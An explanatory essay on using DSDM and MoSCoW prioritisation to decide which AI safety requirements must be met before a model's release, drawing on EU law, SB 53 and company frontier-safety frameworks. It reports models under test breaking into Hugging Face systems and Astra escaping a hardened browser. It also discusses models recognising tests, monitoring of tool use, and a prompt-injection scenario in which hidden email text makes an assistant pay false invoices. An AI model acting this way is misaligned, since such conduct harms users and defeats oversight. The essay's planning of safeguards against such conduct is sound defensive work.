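# Using DSDM and MoSCoW prioritisation to decide which AI safety requirements must be met before release

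## How DSDM fixes time, cost and quality and lets scope vary

The Dynamic Systems Development Method (DSDM) is for running projects that have to finish by a set date. A group of companies created it in 1994 for building business software, and organisations have since used it for other kinds of project. A team that follows DSDM fixes the time, cost and quality of its project near the start and lets the scope (the features and other requirements it delivers) vary. The team sorts those requirements by importance in advance. If time runs short, it drops the least important ones first and keeps the date.

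AI companies face a similar decision when they prepare a new model for release. They have a planned date and more work than they can be certain of finishing. Part of that work is meeting safety requirements, which are conditions on the model, its safeguards or the evidence about them that are meant to prevent harm. Some of these requirements must be met before outsiders use the model, while others could perhaps wait. DSDM gives companies a procedure for deciding which are which well before the deadline, though it is open to doubt whether a project should trade away safety at all.

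For this purpose, an AI release consists of a model, safeguards, tests, users and a planned date. The model is the trained system. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as refusal training (teaching the model to decline dangerous requests), classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring of how people use the model. Tests provide evidence about what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The users may be the general public or a selected group. A restricted release is limited to certain users, functions or degrees of autonomy.

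In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the company first previewed models of this class, it said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. In DSDM's terms, certain safeguards were a "must" for the general release but a lower priority for the restricted one.

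That translation is not Anthropic's own. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it uses DSDM to run its releases, so the method is useful here as a model of the decision, not as a description of the industry. It is also an imperfect fit. *Agile Software Development Methods* (2017), a review that Pekka Abrahamsson and colleagues first published in 2002, cites the judgement of Jennifer Stapleton, who wrote an early book on DSDM, that the method suits business systems better than engineering or scientific applications. Building and testing a frontier model looks more like the latter. The same review lists questions an organisation should ask before adopting DSDM, including whether the requirements are flexible. If they have all been fixed in detail already, the method has little to offer. Where a law sets the exact wording of a safety requirement, DSDM can help only with the work around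 it.

### Where the method came from

In the early 1990s most large organisations built software by the "waterfall" approach, in which each step has to finish before the next begins. *The DSDM Agile Project Framework* (2014), the DSDM Consortium's handbook, says that projects were too big and too long, that managers measured progress in percentages instead of finished pieces, and that the result was often late and often the wrong thing. Some teams had tried the opposite, rapid application development (RAD), in which users and developers sat together and built the software through discussion, demonstrations and quick feedback. RAD was fast, but it dropped much of the analysis and design that had kept quality up, and it left companies with systems that were hard to support or enlarge.

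DSDM was an attempt to make rapid application development (RAD) more disciplined without slowing it down. According to the Agile Business Consortium's *About the Consortium*, sixteen organisations met in London and founded the DSDM Consortium, as it was called until 2016, and a first version of the method followed within six months. Arie van Bennekum of the Consortium was one of the 17 signatories of the 2001 Agile Manifesto, the short statement of values behind most software development since. The method has been free to read and use since 2007.

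It is hard to establish how well DSDM works. Abrahamsson and colleagues reported that it had been widely used in Britain since the mid-1990s and pointed to eight case studies in Stapleton's book, but in 2002 they could identify no research on the method outside the Consortium. The handbook's claims about reliable delivery rest mostly on practitioners' experience.

The 2014 DSDM handbook is still the current one. The Agile Business Consortium's page for the framework lists no later edition, its shop page presents the handbook as current guidance, and the copy it posted in 2026 still carries the line "First printed June 2014". In July 2024, the Agile Business Consortium (2024) announced the third version of AgilePM, a guide and certification it drew from DSDM's project-management material. Slides from APMG International, *AgilePM® version 3* (2024), show that this version adopts the language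 of Scrum, another agile method, so that a "timebox" becomes a "sprint". A second edition of the AgilePM reference book has been the core text for its exams since September 2025. These AgilePM updates don't replace the DSDM handbook, and the handbook's terms still apply to DSDM.

### What gives way when a project runs late

Every project has to balance time, cost, features and quality. Fixing all four at the outset works only if nobody changes their mind and nothing goes wrong. It is therefore useful to decide at the start which of the four to protect when problems arise and which to negotiate, as the Agile Business Consortium says in *Philosophy and Fundamentals*.

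In a traditional project, the features are fixed because the customer has a specification and expects all of it. When work falls behind, the manager either moves the date or adds people, which raises the cost and often makes a late project even later. Under that pressure, teams also skip quality checks and cut back on testing, so quality falls even though no one decided that it should. Cutting back on testing is especially dangerous for an AI release, because most of the evidence about safety comes from testing. Yet a company that has promised every feature and will not move its date has few other ways to make up the lost time.

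DSDM fixes time, cost and quality at the end of its Foundations phase and lets the features (the requirements, in the broad sense) vary. Foundations follows a short feasibility study and should last no more than a few weeks, even for a large project. The team works out why the project is worth doing, roughly what the solution will be, and who will do what by when. It covers the full breadth of the work but deliberately leaves the detail for later. By the end of the phase, the team has a confirmed date and a list of requirements, each with a priority. If the project later needs slack, the team drops or defers the lowest-priority requirements, with the agreement of the people who commissioned the work.

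In DSDM, "quality" means a level agreed beforehand, not the best possible result. The team defines that level through acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions, set before work on a requirement starts, that show whether the requirement is met. One of DSDM's eight principles is "Never compromise quality", which the DSDM Consortium takes to mean that a team should aim neither below nor above the agreed level.

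A safety requirement can be a matter of scope or of quality. For example, whether a release includes a classifier that screens requests for help with cyberattacks is a matter of scope, so the team could in principle leave it out. How many harmful requests the classifier must catch is a matter of quality, which the team cannot negotiate. Under DSDM, a company might openly agree to release without a lesser safeguard, but it could not ship an essential one at half its agreed strength and count the requirement as met. This rule is stricter than it first looks, because a team can usually weaken a test more quietly than it can delete a requirement from a list.

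DSDM also includes a formal release decision. In the Deployment phase, the team assembles what it has built, reviews it and only then puts it into use. In the review, the team checks whether the proposed release meets the appropriate standards and is complete enough to be viable. This review can be a checklist for a simple product or, for a complex one, a workshop that ends in a "go" or "no-go".

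### Must, should, could and won't

DSDM sorts requirements using MoSCoW, which stands for Must Have, Should Have, Could Have and Won't Have this time. According to the Agile Business Consortium, labels such as high, medium and low are weaker because they don't set definite expectations, and people are tempted to put everything in the middle category.

A must is a requirement without which the release does not go ahead. There are four grounds for calling something a must:

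- there would be no point in delivering on the target date without it;
- the product would not be legal without it;
- the product would be unsafe without it;
- the solution would not be viable without it.

Any of these can be enough. The third, "Unsafe without it", is in the method's own text, so a technique for meeting business deadlines doesn't have to be stretched to take account of safety. The current handbook has always included safety alongside legality and viability as a reason to stop a release. But the rules don't define how unsafe a release must be before it is stopped. They contain no threshold, no measure of harm and no instruction about who should judge, and these are exactly the points on which informed people disagree about AI models.

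The musts together form the Minimum Usable Subset (the Consortium writes "SubseT" so that the capitals spell MUST). A DSDM project guarantees to deliver this subset even in the worst case. It can do so because the team has planned to drop anything else on the list if necessary.

A "should" requirement is important but not vital. Leaving it out may be painful and may require a workaround, perhaps a temporary one, but the solution remains viable. A "could" requirement is desirable, but leaving it out does less damage, so teams drop coulds first when a deadline is at risk. The two differ in degree, according to how much pain an omission causes and how many people it affects. The Consortium advises teams to agree on objective criteria for telling them apart before collecting any requirements. It also supplies questions for testing a proposed "must", the most direct of which is whether the project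 would be cancelled without it.

"Won't Have this time" covers requirements the team has agreed not to deliver in the current period. They stay on the Prioritised Requirements List, the project's running record of requests, so that nobody adds them back informally or later assumes they were promised.

The words "this time" matter for all four categories, because a priority always applies to a particular period. A requirement can have different priorities for the whole project, for the current increment (a stage that ends in a delivery) and for the current few weeks of work. The Consortium gives the example of a facility for archiving old data. The system must have one before the project ends, but it could run for months without it, so the facility may be only a Could Have for the first increment. Delaying archiving is harmless, but whether a safeguard can wait depends on what users can do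 with the model in the meantime, because adding the safeguard in the third month does not undo harm done in the first.

### Inside a timebox

DSDM teams work in timeboxes, fixed periods by the end of which the team must have met an agreed objective, usually by completing one or more products. In *Timeboxing*, the Agile Business Consortium says the best length is two to four weeks, long enough to achieve something and short enough to keep people focused. A looser kind of timebox resembles a Scrum sprint, but the structured kind shows more clearly when the checks happen.

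Suppose a team has three weeks to build the cyberattack classifier. The team starts with a kick-off of one to three hours, in which everyone involved confirms that the objective is still feasible and, where possible, agrees the acceptance criteria. These might be that the classifier must block at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of harmful test requests and wrongly block no more than 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

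Investigation comes next and takes 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, about two or three days. The team works through the requirements in detail, settles any criteria left vague at the kick-off, plans its tests and, if it can, builds a rough first version. The Consortium calls it extremely risky to enter a timebox without understanding the acceptance criteria. For example, a team that sets a classifier's pass mark after seeing the first results will be tempted to choose one the classifier has already reached.

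Refinement takes 60 to 80 per cent of the effort, or nine to twelve days here. The team builds and tests in parallel, in order of priority. The person who builds a product checks it, and someone else, normally the team's tester, prepares an independent check. The DSDM Consortium warns that this independent check can take as long as making the product. Refinement ends with a review, often a demonstration, after which the team starts no new work.

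Consolidation takes the last 10 to 20 per cent of the timebox. The team carries out the actions from the review, runs the final tests and finishes any work required by the organisation's own standards. The close-out follows and again takes one to three hours. There, the Business Visionary, who is responsible for the project's business aims, and the Technical Coordinator, who is responsible for its technical quality, formally accept the results.

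Any product that does not meet its acceptance criteria by the end of the timebox counts as not delivered. If the classifier stops only 93 per cent of the harmful requests and so misses its criteria, the team cannot count it as partly delivered or as delivered with a known issue, and the requirement stays open. The team must then decide whether to take it up in the next timebox, schedule it for later or drop it, because unfinished work does not roll forward automatically. Counting such products as not delivered may be the most valuable rule in the handbook for safety work, because a team could otherwise easily describe a near miss on a safety test as a pass with reservations.

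### How much of the work can be musts

The guarantee behind the Minimum Usable Subset fails if nearly everything is a must, because then there is nothing to drop. The Agile Business Consortium therefore recommends that musts take up no more than about 60 per cent of the effort in a project, and coulds around 20 per cent. That leaves roughly 20 per cent for the shoulds. Won'ts stay out of the sum, so a team cannot pad its contingency with work it never meant to do. Going above 60 per cent is acceptable only if the estimates are known to be accurate, the approach is very well understood, the team already works well together and outside events are unlikely to cause delay. All four have to be true at once, and few teams working on a new AI model could claim even the first two. (Behind the method lies a further assumption, that 80 per cent of a solution's value comes from 20 per cent of the effort,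 which is a claim about business value and may not carry over to safety.)

The percentages refer to effort, not the number of requirements. People confuse the two often enough that the University of St Andrews published a post titled *MoSCoW prioritisation is on effort*, whose author had sat in planning sessions where managers tried to label 60 per cent of the requirements as musts. Its example is a small project with ten requirements, four of them musts. The musts account for 44 of the estimated 91 points (a relative measure of work), so 40 per cent of the requirements take 48 per cent of the effort. The gap can be far wider, since the largest of those musts is nearly seven times the size of the smallest.

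Suppose an AI release has 100 person-days of work available and 16 requirements, some about safety and some for ordinary product features. Only four are musts, but together they need 60 of the 100 person-days. One of the four, a classifier, then turns out to need 15 person-days more than the team estimated.

| Priority | Requirements | Planned person-days | Person-days after the overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
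| Must | 4 | 60 | 75 |
| Should | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Could | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 100 | 100 |

In a traditional project, the total would rise to 115 person-days and the date or the budget would move. Under DSDM, the total stays at 100 and the team drops 15 person-days of coulds, keeping all the musts and shoulds. If the overrun had been 25 person-days, the team would have dropped every could and 5 person-days of shoulds. The plan can absorb an overrun of 40 person-days, so the musts could exceed their estimate by two thirds before any of them was at risk. If the musts had taken up 90 person-days from the start, an overrun of about 11 per cent on them would have used up all the slack.

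This example depends on two conditions. First, the team must discover the overrun while the coulds are still undone, because dropping finished work frees no time. DSDM addresses this by having teams bring the more important requirements up to the agreed quality before they start on the lesser ones. Second, 15 extra days must be enough to finish the job. That is a fair assumption for a data-entry screen but a weaker one for a safeguard that nobody has yet made work, because the extra days may only lead to another failed attempt.

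The category also determines who can drop a requirement. A team can normally drop a Could Have without asking permission and report it afterwards. Dropping a Must Have changes the project's scope, and someone above the team has to make that decision. A team that is running late may therefore drop a safety requirement on its own authority if it was classed as a Could Have, so the original classification matters more than it may seem in a planning workshop months before the release.

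## Collecting the safety requirements that law and company policy already fix

A team planning a release should begin its list with the safety requirements it has no authority to lower, which come from law or company policy. People outside the project have already made these requirements Must Haves, so the planning workshop can only discuss how to meet them.

Legal requirements are musts under one of DSDM's four grounds, that the product would not be legal without them. Company policy is less firm because the company can change it. A team working on a single release can't, so for that team the policy works much like law.

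Some rules require a safety result, such as keeping a risk below a certain level. Others require a process, such as an assessment before release, or only disclosure. A company can comply fully with a disclosure rule and still release a dangerous model, so a team that has met every legal duty may not have shown that its release is safe.

### Duties in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems in high-risk uses.

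The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider has to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A company can calculate that figure before training starts, so its team can know by then whether these duties apply.

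The EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk are mainly about process. A provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk, but the Act sets no level of risk at which a model can't be released.

High-risk status depends on what a system is for, not on how powerful it is. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and scoring credit. A company that sells a general chatbot may have no high-risk duties, while one that sells a recruitment tool built on the same model has many, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a formal check of conformity before sale. These rules come closer to requiring a result. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. This is very close to a DSDM acceptance criterion set by law, although the provider still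 chooses the thresholds.

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A team therefore has to check which date applies to its product before it lists these duties as musts.

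The EU's Code of Practice turns the AI Act's broad duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk into a decision about whether to release a model. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer itself sets out in advance how it will decide what is acceptable, normally with measurable tiers. It then compares the model with those tiers, leaves a margin for uncertainty, and places the model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then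 assess it again.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, applies this procedure. Before deployment, OpenAI tests the model against scores, fixed in advance, that suggest it may have reached a new risk tier. It then weighs the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Any team could usefully add such conditions to its requirements list, because they show when a must it has already met could become unmet.

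OpenAI has defined tiers for only three of the four risks. Its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, is still exploratory, and the company thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than tests beforehand. On the release date, a team can therefore check that the monitoring works, but it won't have any results from it yet.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a required level of safety, but it does require large developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a large developer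 writes in its framework that it will not deploy a model under certain conditions, it is legally required to keep that commitment, which makes the commitment a Must.

A team that reads only its company's best-known safety policy could therefore miss the one a regulator can enforce. OpenAI has designated its Governance Framework as its statutory document. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53's definitions in compliance documents separate from its main safety policy.

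### Commitments in company policy

The companies' policies are older than these laws and helped to shape them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards.

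OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way for it to reach Critical is to be a research agent better than any human scientist.

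OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines at High require only security controls. At Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

"Severe harm" here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage and no injuries would meet only the Governance Framework's threshold, so a team at OpenAI has to work from both documents.

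The Preparedness Framework also sets out who decides. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final "go/no-go" decision and may accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

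Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds:

- significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training;
- the ability to replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new ones;
- AI systems in positions where they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
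- the automation or dramatic acceleration of research in sensitive fields, beginning with AI itself.

Anthropic would consider the last of these thresholds met if, for instance, its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so a list compiled from them alone would omit the cyber safeguards that separated Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5.

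For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers no weaker than a named earlier version. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

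Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It does not publish one with each release, but if a new public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. Internal experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

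Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. In April 2026, the company added a second category, "tracked capability levels", in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) said of the previous version that the company's risk assessments end in explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, says an internal governance body must approve a safety case before broad deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal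 judgement.

### A must that depends on what the model can do

Most of these company rules are conditional musts. They apply only if the model has a particular capability, which the company may not know until development is well under way. This is awkward for DSDM, in which a team settles its priorities by the end of Foundations. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the best example, because the company has now had to apply it.

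A model reaches this threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The must applies if either condition is met, so a team that wants to show it does not apply has to rule out both. A model that is poor at planning whole attacks still counts as Critical if it can do what the first condition describes.

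OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, early test results and expert opinion led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI applied the stronger requirements even though it hadn't yet shown that Astra had the capability. The burden of proof determines whether such requirements apply while the evidence is incomplete, and on a tight schedule that may be most of the time. If a must applied only after proof, slow testing would postpone the safeguards, whereas if it applies until the company can rule the capability out, slow testing postpones the work.

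The requirements began inside the company, where OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automatic monitoring of all of Astra's work with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

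These measures were also a response to an earlier incident, in which other OpenAI models under test had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage before release, so the team has to set an earlier deadline for some safeguards, the date on which it first runs the model with tools.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because material from that test might have leaked into Astra's training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the machine running it.

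To meet the must-have requirement, OpenAI's safeguards then had to stop malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model might take on its own. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on both problems, a delay that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

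A team can put a conditional must on its list from the first day if it also records the trigger. The entry should include which capability brings the must into force, which tests the team will use to detect that capability and when, who decides whether the model has it, and what applies while the answer is uncertain. Under a sensible rule in OpenAI's framework, work on the safeguards starts before a formal finding, as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

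More such requirements may follow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI was still writing the framework for this, so a team could not yet list it as a fixed must, but a team planning a long training run would be wise to allow for it.

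### Where the rules leave room for judgement

Most of the rules combine a fixed duty with a condition that triggers it, and leave the hardest question to someone's judgement.

| Rule | Unconditional | Conditional on a capability | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and a summary of training data | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes from training compute | How far to reduce the risk |
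| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, testing against preset thresholds and a conformity check for every high-risk use | None, because the use is the trigger | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU Code of Practice | A decision on risk before a signatory markets a systemic-risk model | Safeguards that match the risk tier | What counts as acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | For large developers, publishing and following a framework, and reporting on new models | None in the law itself | Whatever the developer's framework leaves open |
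| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability tests before each covered deployment | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | A written justification for accepting the risk | Safeguards that match the model's capability | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Regular Risk Reports | Weapons protections, and a separate analysis for significantly more capable models | Whether benefits justify risks, and what makes an argument "strong" |
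| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Assessment of frontier models | Mitigation at critical capability levels | Whether the risk is acceptable |

These rules fit DSDM least well in the last column. If a DSDM acceptance criterion requires a classifier to block 95 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests, anyone who runs the test can see whether the classifier has passed. With a requirement to "sufficiently minimize", two experts can read the same results correctly and still disagree about whether it has been met.

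On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves 85 successes in every 1,000 attempts before any other safeguard applies. Whether this is acceptable depends on how well the classifiers and monitoring catch what gets past the model, how persistent the attackers are and how much harm one success could do. OpenAI published no minimum refusal rate for releasing Astra, so an outsider could not have said whether a rate of 85 per cent would still have met the Must Have requirement.

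After OpenAI issued the current version of the framework in April 2025, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and said OpenAI had left it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

However, there are good reasons not to replace the judgement with a number. Attackers change their methods, so a pass mark set in spring may mean little by autumn. A fixed test can leak into the training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. It admits that the drawback of this flexibility is that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly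 from another's.

Deciding whether a trigger has been met also takes judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research then in its policy. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A team can still use judgement but support it with measurable criteria. OpenAI's framework already calls for a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it, and the team can use those thresholds as acceptance criteria. The 30-minute limit on investigating an alarm is just as easy to check, because the teams either cleared the alarm in time or had to pause the work.

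For the cyberattack classifier, the requirements list might then contain one Must Have with two layers. The lower layer would set measurable criteria for the share of harmful requests the classifier blocks, the share of ordinary requests it wrongly blocks, and the time it takes to respond to a new method of attack. The upper layer would be the company's finding that the safeguards as a whole are sufficient. It would name the person who makes this finding, list the evidence they must see, and set a date early enough that they can still say no.

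The must is met only if the classifier reaches its agreed mark and the decision-maker considers the risk acceptable. Under DSDM's rules, missing the mark leaves the must unmet even if the decision-maker is satisfied and the explanation for the miss is reasonable.

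## Sorting the remaining safety requirements into must, should and could

Law and company policy set the priority of only some safety requirements. The project team has to sort the rest, which is easiest to understand from a particular release.

Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that reads a customer's email, browses the web and makes payments from a linked bank account. A customer could ask it to find the latest electricity bill, check the tariff online and pay the supplier. The release will cover 20,000 customers, who will make about 100,000 payments a week through the assistant. The company's main worry is hidden instructions. An attacker can put text in an email or on a web page that tells the assistant to pay a false invoice or pass on private messages, and the assistant may follow it as if the customer had written it.

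### Scope or quality

The team first has to decide whether a safety requirement is part of scope, which DSDM lets a project reduce, or part of quality, which it doesn't. The handbook leaves this open. The DSDM Consortium separates functional requirements, which describe what a product does, from non-functional ones, such as security and reliability, which describe how well it does it. Non-functional requirements sound like quality, but teams put both kinds on the Prioritised Requirements List and give both a priority. A team could therefore rank a security requirement as a "could" and drop it without breaking any rule.

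A safety requirement's priority depends on whether it limits the model's behaviour or calls for a safeguard, a test or a published document.

Limits on behaviour are part of quality. A product can't do what a missing feature would have allowed, but an assistant without a rule against acting on hidden instructions will still do something when one arrives, and nobody will have agreed what it should do. The team can only choose how reliable the limit has to be.

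Safeguards are mostly a matter of scope, because different safeguards can often serve the same purpose. The DSDM Consortium advises teams to write down the need and leave the solution open. For example, a car requires "a means of propulsion", and an engine is one option. For the assistant, the need is that no money leaves the account without the customer's knowing approval. The team can use an approval screen or a phone call, and can swap one for the other as long as it still requires that approval.

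Tests are harder to sort. The DSDM Consortium recommends prioritising them by MoSCoW, so a team decides which tests it must, should or could run and which parts of the product it won't test this time, then ranks the defects it finds in the same way. This advice is mainly for retesting a product after changing part of it, when there is no time to recheck everything. The team estimates where the change may have caused a defect and how much harm that defect would do. This often works in ordinary software, since a new invoice layout is unlikely to break the login page. But further training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to change, so the team has much weaker grounds for choosing what to leave untested.

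The test for a must has to be a must too. If the approval screen is a must and its test is only a should, the team can skip the test, release on time and report every must as delivered without knowing whether the screen works. That test is part of quality, which DSDM fixes. Extra tests, such as a second round on a rarely used browser, can be treated as scope, which the team can reduce.

A document's priority depends on who relies on it. If customers need instructions to understand what they are approving, the instructions are part of the safeguard and have the same priority. A public report on the tests is negotiable scope unless law or policy requires it.

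### Asking the handbook's questions about safety

Most of the Agile Business Consortium's questions for sorting requirements need some adjustment for safety.

For each requirement, the team should ask what would happen if it weren't met, and whether the company would then cancel the project. With an ordinary feature the consequences are obvious at once, because without a payment function nobody can pay. But if the assistant obeys hidden instructions, nothing may happen for weeks, until an attacker sends the same false invoice to every customer in one afternoon. The team should therefore consider what could happen in a bad case, who would be harmed, and whether the company could undo the harm. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but the company can't undo the leak of a private email. A requirement is also a must if the company would hold back this release until it was met, even if it wouldn't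 cancel the project.

The Consortium then asks people to imagine learning, the night before deployment, that the team can't deliver one of the musts. If they wouldn't stop the deployment, the requirement isn't a must. That answer shows how much an ordinary feature matters, but for a safety requirement it may only show how much pressure people are under, so someone with no stake in the release date should answer as well. The test may also be unfinished, or two testers may disagree about the result. A team that would stop for a known failure but deploy without a clear result is treating missing evidence as evidence that the requirement has been met.

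Under the MoSCoW rules, a requirement with a workaround, even a manual and painful one, is not a must. In safety work, the workaround is a compensating control, a temporary measure that covers for the unmet requirement. For example, a team might want to lower automatic screening for suspicious payments to a should because a daily cap on payments to new payees would limit the losses. But if the cap is also a should, the team could drop the screening because the cap exists, then later drop the cap as well. The cap therefore justifies lowering the priority of the screening only if the team makes the cap a must and tests it.

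The cap also has to control the risk well enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a useful standard in *ALARP "at a glance"*: a company that wants to depart from recognised good practice must show that its own measures control the risk at least as effectively. With a cap of £100 a day for each customer, an attack on all 20,000 customers could still take £2 million in a day, so the company would need a cap on the total as well.

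The same calculation applies to manual workarounds. The assistant makes about 14,000 payments a day, so if ten employees each checked 300, about 11,000 would go unchecked. The employees would also have to read customers' private messages to judge the payments. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, says that when a measure moves risk onto other people, the added risk counts against it. Its example is a site that replaces bulk storage of a dangerous substance with drums, which protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums.

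A must can't depend on a should or a could, because the team might drop either one. Safety requirements often have dependencies that nobody has written down. For example, if the model writes the text on the approval screen, a hidden instruction that manipulates the model can also change what the customer sees. The screen has to take the payee and the amount directly from the payment system, so that connection is a must too.

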